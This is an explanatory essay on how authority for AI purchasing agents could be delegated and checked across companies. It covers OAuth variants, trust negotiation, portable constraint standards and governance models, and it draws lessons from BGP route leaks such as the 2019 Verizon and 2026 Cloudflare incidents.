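Reece lists ten requirements for any mechanism that carries authority between organizations. The last four concern revocation, audit records, compatibility with existing formats and human approval. The first six bear directly on how permission travels:

- **R1:** Authority can pass through several steps, and B can verify from what it receives that no step exceeded the one before.
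- **R2:** B can verify authority from A without an earlier agreement between them about this particular kind of interaction.
- **R3:** B can decide without contacting A at that moment.
- **R4:** B can confirm that the caller holds the key that goes with the credential, so a stolen copy is useless.
- **R5:** The credential identifies the principal, and B can verify that no intermediary changed it.
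- **R6:** B can take account of both the agent's authority and the principal's rights, and allow an action only when both permit it.

Three of these need more explanation.

**R3 and checking tokens with A.** Suppose B checks the token with A's server on every request, and each check takes a tenth of a second. An agent that looks up 300 parts before it orders would spend 30 seconds waiting. If A's server works 99.9 percent of the time, it is down for nearly nine hours a year, and during those hours B has to reject the agent's requests even though B's own system is working. If C checks with A too, freight bookings also stop.

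If C checks with A, A learns which freight company B uses and when, which B may prefer to keep private. This privacy problem is easy to underrate when considering only A and B, since A may welcome a log of its own agent's purchases.

Chaining is a compromise in which the agent, rather than B, contacts A. If B's access token lasts ten minutes, the agent needs a new one about six times an hour, however many requests it makes. The drawback is that B may keep honoring a permission for some minutes after A has withdrawn it.

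When company A's agent tries to amend an order in company B's system, B has to check both that the agent may amend orders and that this particular order belongs to A. Otherwise the agent could become a confused deputy, a program tricked into misusing its authority. A decides what its agent may do, while B's database records whose order it is.

B can combine the two answers only if the principal's identity reaches it intact, so R6 depends on R5. Ordinary scopes are also not specific enough, because a scope like "amend orders" doesn't identify a particular order. The OAuth extension Rich Authorization Requests lets software describe an action in more detail, including amounts and particular items. Parecki and colleagues' grant can include such a description.

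**R2 and whose key it is.** Reece separates two easily confused problems. The first is how B obtains a key for a company it has never dealt with. Technology can solve this by having A publish its key at a standard address on its website, where B's software can fetch it. The second is whether the key belongs to the real manufacturer. If a fraudster registers a web address one letter away from A's and publishes a key there, B can fetch that key just as easily, and the fraudster's signatures will pass B's checks.

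Someone has to connect the key to the company, perhaps by writing A's web address into a contract or by calling a number that B already had. Reece suggests that hosts check this more carefully when more is at stake. B might let any agent with a published key read its catalogue, but require a signed contract before shipping $9,000 of parts on credit. When A changes its key, it can sign the new key with the old one, so B can follow the sequence from the key it first verified instead of starting again. But an attacker who could replace B's stored copy of that first key without B noticing could place orders as A.

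### How the mechanisms compare

Set against R1 to R6, each mechanism has gaps:

| Mechanism | R1: narrowing B can verify | R2: no prior agreement | R3: no call to A | R4: useless if stolen | R5: principal unchanged | R6: both questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary OAuth grant | No | No | Yes | Optional | One step only | Possible |
| Token Exchange | No | No | Yes, if signed | Optional | One step only | Possible |
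| Cross-domain chaining | No | Partly | Yes | Optional | One step only | Possible |
| Identity Assertion grant | No | No | Yes | Optional | One step only | Possible |
| Workload identity (certificates) | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Macaroons | Yes, if B issued them | No | Yes | No | Yes | Possible |
| Signed delegation chains | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Possible |

"Partly" under R2 means that B can fetch A's key automatically but must already have decided to accept A. "Optional" under R4 means that companies can tie a token to a key but don't have to. Schwenkschuster and colleagues acknowledge that bearer tokens are still the most common kind. "Possible" under R6 means that the credential can identify the principal and limit the agent, but B has to do the checking.

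The four OAuth methods perform similarly. They work reasonably well when A deals directly with B, but they fail R1 because the recipient sees only the latest result. Signed delegation chains do best, but companies don't simply adopt them, partly because B can enforce "order at most $5,000" only if it knows what counts toward the $5,000, and companies have no common vocabulary for such limits. Most business systems also already accept OAuth tokens and would need new software to accept anything else, so the OAuth drafts would require much less work from B.

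Even a mechanism that met all six requirements would protect B only if the agent had no other way in. Reece uses the term "ambient authority" for other ways in, such as the buyer's own password or a logged-in browser. If the agent has one of these, a valid credential proves what the agent presented, but not that A's grant controlled what it did. Perplexity's Assistant worked inside the shopper's own Amazon account, so Amazon had no grant to inspect. Reece puts the solution outside the draft's scope because it depends on how A sets up the agent and on whether B can tell an agent from a person. B can tell them apart only if agents identify themselves, which Perplexity declined to do.

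### Where the standards work stands

NIST has so far concentrated on agents that a company knows about. Its February concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), asked companies how AI agents differ from other software agents and how existing standards might need to change. *Shaping the future of AI security*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, lists OAuth, SPIFFE and MCP among the standards NIST is considering. It also notes that the project doesn't aim to manage external agents from untrusted sources, though later phases may.

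The paper drew more than 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*). On October 27, NIST published the second post in a series on agent identity, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). NIST expects that many uses can rely on the methods people already use to share access to digital tools.

This sounds like a disagreement with Reece, but I'd be wrong to call it one on the A-B-C example.

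NIST's view fits the step from A to B, where two companies with a contract can use chaining or A's identity provider. Reece is concerned with cases where B passes authority on to C, or where the companies have never dealt with each other.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews 89 sources and finds that few documented deployments reliably meet three conditions from end to end: every consequential action can be traced to a person, stays within what that person delegated, and can be challenged afterwards. The main gaps it identifies are in enforcing permissions at the moment an agent calls a tool and in limiting the combined effect of many separately permitted actions. These findings are consistent with South's doubts about OAuth between domains and with Reece's stronger claim that no widely deployed mechanism covers several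 steps across organizations.

The IETF is still deciding what to do about it. Reece's draft, last revised on August 31, 2026, remains one person's proposal. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) describes discussions of agent identity at the IETF's recent San Francisco meeting, in the OAuth and WIMSE groups and in a session on tracing delegation among agents. That session was a "birds of a feather" meeting, which the IETF uses to explore whether a topic needs a working group. Flanagan observes that the internet standards community has worked on authentication, delegation and accountability for decades, and that agents mostly make the unresolved problems arise faster and at a larger scale.

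For now, B can book the freight in its own name. C then deals with B as an ordinary customer and doesn't have to evaluate A's authority, which is the hardest part. B takes on the risk that A didn't want the shipment, but its contract with A can specify who pays in that case.

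## How could two organizations agree on what an agent may do?

Suppose B has checked the signatures and knows that a $9,000 order comes from A's purchasing agent, under a mandate that A issued. The two companies can still disagree about whether the $9,000 includes tax, how long A has to cancel, or who approves an order above B's limit. Conversely, two companies can have a signed contract even though neither one's software can recognize the other's.

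Researchers studied a version of this problem long before AI agents existed, when they asked how a computer should treat a request from a stranger. Their answers show how much software can settle by itself and what people still have to agree on.

### Trust management and trust negotiation

In *Decentralized Trust Management* (1996), Blaze, Feigenbaum and Lacy criticized the usual way of deciding on a request, which was to identify the signer and look up that name in a list of permitted users. If B has never heard of the signer, the name doesn't help B decide. They proposed that B's software instead check whether the credentials sent with the request prove that the request complies with B's policy. They called this trust management and built a program, PolicyMaker, that could make this check for any application.

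For example, B's policy might be to accept orders of up to $10,000 from any company that a certain trade association vouches for. A's agent sends an order for $9,000 with two credentials. In one, the association states that A's key belongs to a member. In the other, A states that the agent's key may be used to order up to $20,000 of parts. B's software can follow the chain from B's policy to the association, then to A and the agent, and accept the order without having an entry for either A or the agent.

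This works only if A knows what to send and is willing to send it. Also, an extra credential in PolicyMaker could turn a refusal into an acceptance but never the reverse, so B had no natural way to write a rule such as "unless A has already spent too much this week".

Winsborough, Seamons and Jones took up the problem of willingness in *Automated Trust Negotiation* (2000). In their scheme, each credential has its own release policy, which specifies what the other side must show first. A negotiation between A and B could go like this:

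1. A's agent asks to order on credit.
2. B asks for A's business registration and a credit reference.
3. A sends the registration, which it shows to anyone. It shows its credit reference only to members of the trade association, so it asks B for proof of membership.
4. B sends its membership credential.
5. A sends the credit reference, and B accepts the order.

The paper describes two strategies. Under the eager strategy, each side sends every credential its release policies currently allow, until the request succeeds or neither side has anything new to send. This is simple and finds a solution if there is one, but it discloses more than necessary. Under the parsimonious strategy, the two sides first exchange only requests for credentials, and disclose the credentials once they have found a sequence of disclosures that will work.

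Requests also reveal information. If B asks for a credit score above a certain level, A learns B's lending standard, and so does any competitor that sends B a similar request. A's replies can also reveal its credit record. If A answers questions about its credit only when its record is clean, B learns nearly as much from a refusal as it would from the record. Winsborough and Li suggested in 2002 that a company should attach its release rule to a subject, such as credit, and follow the rule whether or not it holds the credential in question. A would then demand proof of membership before discussing credit at all.

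Two cautious parties can also deadlock if each waits for the other to disclose its credentials first. Li, Du and Boneh showed in 2003 how cryptography can avoid this. B can encrypt a message so that A can read it only if A holds a particular credential, and B does not learn whether A has it.

However, even a successful negotiation of this kind doesn't change anyone's terms. B's limit is still $10,000 after the exchange. The software searches for a way to satisfy two fixed policies, and if there isn't one, it reports failure. Someone at A or B then has to decide whether to change a policy.

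### Calculating what the agent may do

Once the policies are fixed, the agent's effective authority is whatever all of them permit. It helps to separate three sets of actions:

- **M**, A's mandate, is what A has authorized its agent to do.
- **P**, B's policy, is what B lets outside agents do.
- **R**, A's entitlement, is what A may do as B's customer, whether it acts through an agent or a person.

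The effective authority is the intersection, M ∩ P ∩ R. When the limits are amounts of money, this is the smallest of the three.

*Digital Identity for Agentic Systems* (Madhira, 2026) gives the rule for the first two sets: A's credential sets a limit that B may lower but never raise. The third set is easy to forget because a company's agent and its staff often have the same rights. But Surapani and colleagues point out that an operator may give its agent tools that a particular user isn't entitled to use.

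Suppose that B sells some parts only to customers with an export license, and that A doesn't have one. Four orders then come out as follows:

| Order from A's agent | A's mandate | B's policy | A's entitlement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $9,000 of standard parts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Accepted |
| $14,000 of standard parts | Yes | Only if a person approves | Yes | Held |
| $9,000 of licensed parts | Yes | Yes | No | Refused |
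| A seventh $9,000 order in one week | No | Yes | Yes | Accepted by mistake |

The intersection can be well defined even though nobody calculates it, as the last row shows. B can't see A's weekly cap, so it calculates only P ∩ R and takes M on trust.

B could also raise its $10,000 limit without telling A. If A wants a person to look at every order above $10,000, it should write that rule into its own mandate.

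For the freight booking, all three sets are different. C needs to know whether B has authorized its system to book freight, what C allows outside systems to book, and what B is entitled to as C's customer. In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey of recent research, Zhou and Zhang (2026) make the general point that a valid permission at one boundary doesn't establish permission at the next. Madhira recommends that, by default, B book under its own authority rather than pass A's authority on to C. A chain of signatures can show where authority came from, but not who controlled the software that used it. A break-in at one company could also let an intruder use authority that another company had granted.

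### When the same number means two things

Taking the smaller of $20,000 and $10,000 makes sense only if both companies measure the same thing. Suppose A counts an order before tax, B counts it after tax, and the tax is 20 percent. B's $10,000 limit is then $10,000 ÷ 1.2, or about $8,333, by A's count. The $9,000 order that seemed to be within both limits is $10,800 by B's count, so B's system holds it. A's staff see a $9,000 order held despite a $10,000 limit and reasonably conclude that B's system is broken.

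This error is a nuisance but does little harm, because it makes B too strict. The reverse is dangerous. If A means its $20,000 mandate to include tax but B compares it with the pre-tax price, B will accept a $19,000 order that costs A $22,800 after tax. Both systems record a successful check, so A only learns of the overspend when the invoice arrives.

Reid and colleagues call this mismatch in meaning "semantic divergence". A's signature proves that A wrote "20000", but the two organizations interpret that figure differently, so better signatures don't help.

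Bucci and Lu, in *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early draft for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, trace the problem to the step before any message is sent, when an organization puts its rules into a credential. Those rules come from contracts, job roles and laws, and a credential can hold only a simplified version of them. A's finance director may think of the limit as "$20,000, all in, except for urgent repairs", but the credential records only the $20,000. Software applies the simplified rule even when it gives a silly result that a human employee would often notice.

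Someone can also exploit the ambiguity. If A's limit covers the price of the goods but not other charges, a dishonest supplier could quote $19,500 for parts and add $6,000 for "handling".

Reid and colleagues suggest several remedies that suit A and B. The two could define the important terms in their agreement and state which reading prevails in a dispute. Before an order becomes binding, both agents could send a structured statement of what they think they are agreeing to. For the $9,000 order, this might list $9,000 for parts, $1,800 for tax, and a total of $10,800. Each company would compare its limit with the relevant line, so they wouldn't need to count the same way. This last remedy seems the most useful because it catches differences that nobody anticipated when writing the definitions.

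### A portable standard for authorization

Madhira's paper proposes a standard that would let different companies interpret an authorization in the same way. It separates the authorization from the signed container that holds it, which may be any of several existing token formats, and from the software that checks it. Only the authorization needs a new standard. It must identify the agent, the issuing organization, the permitted actions, and the constraints on those actions.

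There are four basic types of constraint: a limit on a number, a window of time, a list of allowed or forbidden values, and a pattern that some text must match. In simplified form, A's authorization could read:

```
action:     place order
amount:     at most 20000 USD
time:       Monday to Friday, until December 31
recipient:  supplier B or supplier D
item:       begins with "parts/standard/"
```

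Madhira deliberately kept the list short. A full programming language could express more, but companies would all have to run it the same way, and small differences between their software could produce different answers. With four simple types, any two correct programs should give the same answer about whether an order meets A's constraints. B and D may still reach different decisions overall, since each can add its own limits.

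An order must satisfy every constraint. B's software refuses the order if it doesn't recognize a type of constraint, or if the order lacks a field that a constraint mentions. This is a sensible default for security, but legitimate orders will fail whenever the two companies' systems aren't compatible. Madhira therefore adds two mechanisms to make them compatible.

One way is to use a shared vocabulary. Companies can keep their own field names, and a mapping file records, for example, that B's "order_total" corresponds to the standard's "core.amount". The software checks that both fields hold the same type of data and refuses to proceed if the mapping is missing, out of date or contradictory. But the standard defines "core.amount" only as a monetary or quantitative value for the current action, with a separate field for the currency, and doesn't specify whether the amount includes tax. If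 A's figure is pre-tax and B's is after-tax, they would still pass the check because both are decimal numbers in dollars. Madhira acknowledges that a wrong mapping can make the software apply the right rule to the wrong input. An industry profile could add separate fields for the two amounts if someone in the industry recognizes the need.

The other mechanism lets A's agent discover B's requirements before it acts. B publishes a signed file at a standard web address, listing the vocabularies it supports, the authorities it trusts and the fields it needs in each order. A's agent reads the file first and can tell whether its credential could work. Unlike the trust negotiation of 2000, this involves no back-and-forth. Madhira rules out negotiation at the moment of decision because the outcome might then depend on how each side's software negotiated.

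The file doesn't include B's private thresholds, so A's agent wouldn't learn the $10,000 limit from it. But if B gives quotes on request and refuses those above the limit, an agent could find the limit by trying different amounts. If the agent knew the limit was below $20,000, eight well-chosen requests would be enough to find it to within $100. B might do better to publish this particular limit, since A gains little by knowing it and both companies would save time on orders that would otherwise fail.

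The standard also has a significant gap for companies that rely on human approval, because its only two answers are allow and deny. It has no equivalent of B's "hold until a person approves", so the $14,000 order would come back as a denial with a reason attached, and A and B would need a separate process to send it to a person.

On the weekly cap, Madhira goes further than most proposals and describes three optional ways to enforce a running total:

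- **A shared counter.** A's credential names a trusted service that records how much the agent has spent. B checks it before accepting an order, so it would refuse the seventh $9,000 order. But if the counter is down, B must refuse everything.
- **A signed voucher.** The agent carries a record of what it has spent, and each supplier updates and signs it. No one has to call a central service. However, the agent could show supplier D an old voucher from before its latest order with B. D might not notice until the voucher was too old to accept.
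- **Separate allowances.** A divides the cap in advance, for example into $30,000 a week for B and $30,000 for D. Neither needs to know about the other. The drawback is that the agent may run out at B while D's allowance sits unused.

Separate allowances are the least elegant of these, but A and B could adopt them tomorrow with one sentence in a contract.

The standard has not been implemented yet. Madhira includes pseudocode and works through one insurance settlement by hand. An insurer's agent with authority to settle claims between $500 and $5,000 asks a repair shop's system to accept $3,200, and the request passes. In a variant, the agent asks for $7,500, and the request fails. Madhira leaves a working implementation, speed measurements and a set of compatibility tests to future work. The claim that independent programs would reach the same decision is plausible because the constraints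 are simple, but unexpected differences tend to appear when several companies write the programs.

### Adding agents to existing permissions

Companies already have rules about which people can see which folders or change which orders, and they don't want to write them all again for agents. In *Overlaying Governance* (2026), Ibrahim and Li, who work at Huawei, add a layer that derives an agent's permissions from those rules.

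The layer stores permissions as a graph of relationships, such as "Bob may view this folder" and "Bob has delegated to this agent". It lets an agent reach a resource when three conditions hold:

1. The agent's authority goes back, directly or through other agents, to a person who may use that resource.
2. The agent has a live session in the part of the organization to which the resource belongs.
3. The resource falls within what was delegated.

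A delegation can carry conditions, including an expiry time. Suppose Bob delegates to an agent for one hour and opens a session for it in the engineering department. The agent can view an engineering folder if Bob can. When the hour ends or someone closes the session, the agent loses access and Bob's permissions stay the same.

Given certain assumptions about the original rules, Ibrahim and Li prove that adding the layer doesn't change what any person may do. Under the same assumptions, they prove that an agent gets access only if some person has the permission, a valid chain of delegation links that person to the agent, and there is a live session in the right place. They don't prove that each delegation in a chain is narrower than the last, because what counts as narrower depends on the business.

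The second result is also limited, because it guarantees that some authorized person has delegated to the agent, but not that the agent is working for that person at the time. Suppose a software vendor runs one purchasing agent for both A and a rival, with live sessions for each. Under the rules as written, the agent could open the rival's orders while doing A's work, because the rival's staff have the necessary permission and have delegated to the same agent. This is another case of the confused deputy problem, which B could avoid by requiring a separate agent identity for each customer.

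Ibrahim and Li, unlike Madhira, built their system and measured its speed. They used OpenFGA, an open-source program for checking permissions, with artificial data modeled on Google Drive and Slack. Their largest test had 1,000 users, 500 agents and about 786,000 stored relationships. The median check took under 7 milliseconds, compared with 5.3 without the extra layer. Some checks were much slower, and the average time roughly doubled in the larger tests, but these delays hardly matter for a purchasing system.

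The more important limitation is that the design assumes one central domain that everybody trusts. It could work well inside B, which already knows which orders belong to A and what outside agents may do. But B would have to learn from A whether a buyer had delegated to the agent and whether the delegation was still in force. The tests had no second organization, so they don't show what happens when these facts arrive late or one side disputes them.

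Madhira's standard and Ibrahim and Li's layer could in principle work together, with the standard carrying A's mandate to B and the layer helping B combine that mandate with its own records. Nobody has yet shown them doing so.

### Policies, promises and reputation

Both designs focus on the moment when B checks a request. Sometimes A has the opposite worry, because it has given B some authority and can't see how B uses it. For instance, A might let B spend up to $500 of A's money on freight, with the carrier chosen by B's system, which A doesn't control.

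One way to handle this combines three things. B's own policies put firm limits on what its system can do. B promises A that it will apply those policies to A's money. A then keeps a record of whether B keeps its promises. For the freight, the steps would be:

1. B sends a signed promise to reject any booking that would take the total above A's limit. The promise lists what B's software needs in order to enforce this: the limit, its currency and expiry date, the price of the booking, and the amount spent so far.
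2. A looks at its record of past dealings with B and decides whether to believe the promise.
3. A issues a credential for up to $500 of freight.
4. B's system books a carrier, using the credential as an input to its own policy check.
5. A compares the invoice or receipt with the promise.
6. A updates its record, and gives B more or less authority next time.

The list of inputs in the first step is a good idea even if the other steps are not. With it, A knows what to put in the credential so that B can enforce it, and the question of tax would come up before any money moved.

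However, A can't verify the promise in advance. B may describe a policy it doesn't have, or a bug may keep it from following the policy it does have. A finds out only from the outcome, which is acceptable for $500 of freight but less so for $500,000. Reputation also works best between companies that deal with each other often. A new supplier has no record, and a dishonest one could behave well on small orders until it received a large one. The scheme is an untested design with sample messages, so there is no evidence yet on how quickly such records would become reliable.

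### Who should set the terms?

All of these designs need somebody to define the vocabulary, choose the trusted authorities and settle disputes. Reid and colleagues sort the possibilities into three tiers. Under singular governance, one organization controls every agent. Under federated governance, several organizations accept a common set of rules, which they may agree on among themselves or take from an intermediary. An open environment has no rules that everyone must follow.

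A and B can't use singular governance unless one buys the other. They can realistically choose a contract between themselves, rules run by a group or a platform, or dealing in the open. A two-party contract counts as a small case of federated governance in this scheme, but its costs differ enough to consider separately.

The main advantage of a contract between two companies is that the terms can fit their relationship. A and B can define "order total", divide the weekly cap, name the people who approve exceptions, and change any of these terms when they cause trouble. Courts already know how to enforce such a contract, and neither company has to wait for an industry to agree on terms.

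The drawback is that each pair of companies needs its own agreement. If 50 manufacturers each buy from 40 suppliers, they need 2,000 agreements, possibly with 2,000 slightly different definitions of an order. Small firms are affected most because much of the work is the same whatever the size of the account. If setting up one customer's agent costs a supplier $2,000 in legal and technical work, that is 0.4 percent of a $500,000 account but 20 percent of a $10,000 one. Small firms also have less say in the terms, so a small supplier with three large customers may have to support three sets of rules, each written by a different customer.

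The members of an industry group could write one set of rules for everybody. Reid and colleagues compare this with international aviation. A flight from Sydney to Singapore involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems, but it is routine because both countries follow a common framework. They also cite a 2025 trial in which the payment network Swift and 13 banks improved fraud detection by sharing patterns instead of customer data.

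A common framework would suit A, B and C well if their industry had one. It would replace the 2,000 agreements with 90 memberships, and a small supplier would need to set up its system only once. But the committees that write such frameworks are slow, and the companies that can spare people for them are usually large, so those companies' existing systems may become the standard. A small firm would pay less to join than it would for 40 contracts, but the rules may be written for software it doesn't own.

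**Rules that a platform sets.** A marketplace or freight exchange can set rules faster because it doesn't need its members' consent to every change. It can reject orders that omit the tax, and give buyers time to cancel before a deal becomes final. It can also see trades that individual members can't, so if A bought all its parts through one platform, the platform could enforce the $60,000 cap across every supplier.

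A platform can also leave some of the terms to its users. In SAGA, a research system that Syros and colleagues presented in 2025, users register their agents with a central provider and write policies about which other agents may contact them. The provider helps enforce these policies, and the agents use cryptographic tokens to control their later interactions. As Zhou and Zhang note, permission to make contact is separate from authorization for later requests. An unknown buyer's agent could therefore ask B for a conversation without gaining the right to place an order. Syros and colleagues tested SAGA on several tasks with different language models and found little loss of speed. SAGA still depends on the provider, which keeps the register and decides who can join it.

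That dependence is the main argument against platforms. A platform can raise its fees, change its rules at short notice, or favor its own agents over its members'. Tencent could limit phone assistants to calls and messages in WeChat because the phone makers had no other way in. Members may also find it hard to leave if the platform keeps their trading history and reputation. Small firms are the most exposed, though they also save the most from not having to negotiate with each customer. They would be safer if platforms had to give notice of new terms, explain exclusions, and let members take their records elsewhere.

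Organizations that agree on rules may still use incompatible technology. Reid and colleagues warn that agents built with tools from Microsoft, Amazon and Google may not work with the same identity systems, and that no institution is clearly responsible for connecting them. A company could then be tied to a vendor as well as a platform.

**An open environment has no common rules.** A's agent can approach any supplier on the internet, and a new supplier can start selling without anyone's permission. This appeals to small firms that established platforms would ignore or overcharge. But each side must treat the other as potentially hostile. Reid and colleagues describe two ways to cope. A company can restrict its agent so tightly that a hostile partner can't do much damage, or it can adopt voluntary standards and deal mainly with others that follow them. Restricting the agent is feasible now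 but makes it much less useful. The voluntary approach needs shared registers of identities and reputations. Most of these are immature, and a dishonest company could inflate its agents' reputations by registering a hundred of them to praise each other.

The terms also might not stay open for long. Madhira's standard includes an option for companies with no earlier relationship, which lets B verify A's credential without having exchanged keys. But B must then check a trusted register to see whether A is a recognized issuer for that industry, and refuse if A isn't listed. Whoever runs the register therefore decides which such companies may trade with each other, which gives them much of the power a platform would have.

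Card payments may develop the same way. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the merchant and the banks on both sides recognize that an agent made a purchase. A shop can sell to an agent it has never dealt with because the card network connects them and its rules bind both sides. If B took payment by card in advance, it would no longer need A's credit reference, and the amount on the payment screen would settle whether $9,000 includes tax. B would still need a way to respond if the customer later claimed that the agent had no authority to buy.

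## How do internet route leaks happen, and what do they predict for agents?

Internet routing has also been an open environment for decades. APNIC's *Analysis of a route leak* (2025) points out that no single body is responsible for it. A network can join without getting permission or showing that it is competent. Tens of thousands of networks nevertheless rely on what their neighbors announce, and when one of them makes a mistake, outsiders can often reconstruct it from public records. Those mistakes suggest some of what could go wrong when organizations pass permissions to each other's agents.

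### How networks exchange routes

Internet providers, companies and universities each run their own network. The networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce which addresses they can reach. Suppose a web company holds a block of 4,096 addresses, written as 104.20.0.0/20. The company announces the block to its neighbors. Each network that passes the announcement on adds its own identifying number, so a distant network learns both the block and the path to it. To cancel the route, the company sends a withdrawal, which spreads the same way.

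If a router has routes to two overlapping blocks of addresses, it uses the route to the smaller block. It therefore chooses a route to half of the company's addresses, a "/21", over the route to the whole /20, regardless of who announced either route.

What a network should pass on depends largely on who pays whom. Herdes, in *A closer look at a BGP anomaly in Venezuela*, describes the usual relationships, which give each neighbor one of three roles:

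- A provider sells the network a connection to the rest of the internet.
- A customer buys such a connection from the network.
- A peer exchanges traffic with the network for free, but only traffic to and from each other's customers.

Under the valley-free rule, a network may pass routes learned from a provider or a peer only to its customers, but it may announce its own routes and its customers' routes to everyone. The name comes from drawing providers above their customers. Traffic may go up to a provider, across to a peer and down again, but it should never go down into a customer's network and back up. If a small company with two providers broke the rule by passing one provider's routes to the other, traffic between these two large carriers could flow through its office connection, and the company would pay both of them for it.

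BGP traditionally does not enforce this rule, so each network has to write it into its export policy, the filter that determines which routes it announces to each neighbor.

### What counts as a leak

Sriram, Montgomery and colleagues (2016), in *Problem Definition and Classification of BGP Route Leaks*, define a leak as "the propagation of routing announcement(s) beyond their intended scope". "Scope" here means the networks that should receive an announcement, whereas a token's scope is the set of actions it permits. The announcement has to violate the intentions of the sender, the receiver or an earlier network on the path. Their document, also known as RFC 7908, lists six types of leak, and the first four are the possible ways to break the valley-free rule:

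| | Passed to a provider | Passed to a peer |
|---|---|---|
| **Learned from a provider** | Type 1 | Type 3 |
| **Learned from a peer** | Type 4 | Type 2 |

In a Type 5 leak, a network announces someone else's addresses as if they were its own. In Type 6, a network lets out routes that it uses only internally.

Most leaks are accidents. Providers often adopt a leaked route because they prefer routes from paying customers to routes to the same destination from peers. Traffic sent along the leaked route may still arrive, but it goes through a network that was never supposed to carry it and may not have the capacity.

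### June 2019: a metals company in the middle

DQE Communications, a regional internet provider in Pennsylvania, used Noction software to balance traffic across its links. The software split other companies' address blocks into smaller ones so that DQE could steer traffic to each part separately. One of these was a /20 block belonging to Cloudflare, which delivers and protects other companies' websites. The software split it into two /21s that Cloudflare had never announced, according to Cloudflare's *How Verizon and a BGP Optimizer Knocked Large Parts of the Internet Offline Today*. The routes to these smaller blocks did no harm inside DQE's network, but routers anywhere else would use them instead of the real route.

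On June 24 they got out, in three steps:

1. DQE announced them to a customer, Allegheny Technologies.
2. Allegheny, a metals manufacturer that also bought a connection from Verizon, announced them to Verizon. This was a Type 1 leak.
3. Verizon announced them to the rest of the internet.

Levy (2019), in *The deep-dive into how Verizon and a BGP Optimizer Knocked Large Parts*, used public routing archives to reconstruct what happened to Cloudflare's addresses. The first leaked route appeared at 10:34:25 UTC and the last disappeared at 12:38:54. Most of the leaked announcements listed this path, in which Level 3 is one of Cloudflare's providers:

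```
Cloudflare > Level 3 > DQE > Allegheny > Verizon > other networks
```

Traffic for Cloudflare flowed the opposite way, from Verizon into the metals company. Toonk (2019) estimated in *Re: CloudFlare issues?*, a message to a network operators' mailing list, that the leak rerouted about 20,000 address blocks belonging to 2,400 networks.

All three networks that passed the routes along made a mistake. DQE let its internal routes reach a customer, Allegheny. Henthorn-Iwane (2019), in *Cloudflare Users Burned by Internet Routing Pile-Up*, doesn't blame Allegheny for accepting routes from its own provider, but Allegheny shouldn't have passed them to Verizon. Verizon's mistake had the largest effect because it turned a local problem into a global one. Allegheny normally announced a single block of addresses, so Verizon could have set its routers to drop the connection if the number of blocks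 suddenly jumped. It could also have compared the announcements with the public registries in which networks list their routes.

Cloudflare blamed Verizon's failure on "sloppiness or laziness". Cloudflare was a victim and so not neutral, but Noction's *Incident response* also found the filtering inadequate at all three networks. Cloudflare and Noction disagreed about Noction's own role. Networks can mark a route NO_EXPORT to tell the network receiving it not to pass it on. Cloudflare's Levy argued that this would have helped immensely. Noction replied that the mark doesn't suit every network and often gets lost between routers.

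At the worst point, Cloudflare lost about 15 percent of its global traffic. The leak also hit Amazon, Facebook and the chat service Discord. Verizon acknowledged only "an intermittent disruption" for some of its home customers, according to The Register's *BGP super-blunder*.

Cloudflare had done nothing wrong and could not stop the leak on its own. Its engineers phoned and emailed until they reached someone at DQE, who stopped sending the routes to Allegheny. More than eight hours after the incident, Verizon had still not replied.

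Three other large carriers, Telia, NTT and AT&T, kept the leak out of their networks. The largest carriers all connect to each other directly, so none of them should offer another a route that runs through a third. The three carriers rejected such routes.

### January 2026: a missing condition

Cloudflare caused the second leak. Herdes and Strickx (2026), in *Route leak incident on January 22, 2026*, explain that a router in Miami had been forwarding some traffic to a data center in Bogotá. After an upgrade, Cloudflare no longer needed this, so its automation removed the list of Bogotá addresses from the router's export policies. In simplified form, a typical policy had contained this rule:

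```
announce a route to outside networks if:
    the route is internal
    the route is on the Bogotá list
```

Without the second condition, the rule covered every internal route. In the router's software, "internal" routes included those that the Miami router had learned from Cloudflare's other routers, and some of those routes had originally come from peers. Cloudflare therefore began to announce other companies' addresses. It passed routes from Meta, a peer, to Lumen, one of its providers, which is a Type 4 leak. It also leaked routes to peers.

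The automation ran at 20:25 UTC and made the same deletion in nine export policies. Cloudflare's network team began to investigate at 20:40, and an operator reversed the change by hand at 20:50, so the leak lasted 25 minutes. It affected only IPv6, the newer of the internet's two addressing systems.

The link between Miami and Atlanta became congested, which slowed traffic for some of Cloudflare's customers and caused some of it to be dropped. The networks whose routes had leaked fared worse, because Cloudflare protects itself with firewalls in Miami that accept only traffic for Cloudflare and its customers. The firewalls discarded everything else that arrived, about 12 gigabits per second at the peak, so that traffic never reached its destination.

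Cloudflare could have prevented this with a second rule against announcing any route received from a peer or provider, whatever the first rule allowed. It has since begun to add one. Lumen could also have blocked the routes, but it passed them on. The published paths run through Telia as well. The filter that protected Telia in 2019 would not have helped, because it checked for a second top-level carrier and neither Cloudflare nor Meta is one.

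Four weeks later, Cloudflare made a similar mistake in a different system. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) describes a cleanup program that was supposed to request only the customer address blocks awaiting deletion. It sent the name of the filter for those blocks without a value, so the server returned every customer block. The program began deleting them and withdrew about 1,100 before an engineer stopped it. The result was an outage rather than a leak, but both incidents began with software that treated a missing condition as no restriction.

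### Four predictions for agents

The same things could happen to permissions that pass between organizations. These four predictions are inferences from routing, not findings about agents:

1. An organization will pass authority sideways, to a party outside the range that the grantor intended.
2. Someone will delete a restriction, perhaps during a routine cleanup, and a narrow grant will become a broad one.
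3. An intermediary will accept authority from a familiar partner without checking whether the partner should have passed it on.
4. Automation will repeat the error many times before a person notices.

All four could happen in one night at supplier B. Suppose A lets B's system read A's production schedule, so that B can time its deliveries, and spend up to $500 of A's money on freight. B has a rule for what it shares with freight company C:

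```
give C a token for a permission if:
    a customer granted the permission to B
    the permission is on the list "north warehouse deliveries"
```

The list contains only permissions to see delivery addresses and dates. Then B closes its north warehouse, and a cleanup program deletes the list. With the list gone, the rule covers every permission that any customer has granted to B, and B's system issues C a token for each one.

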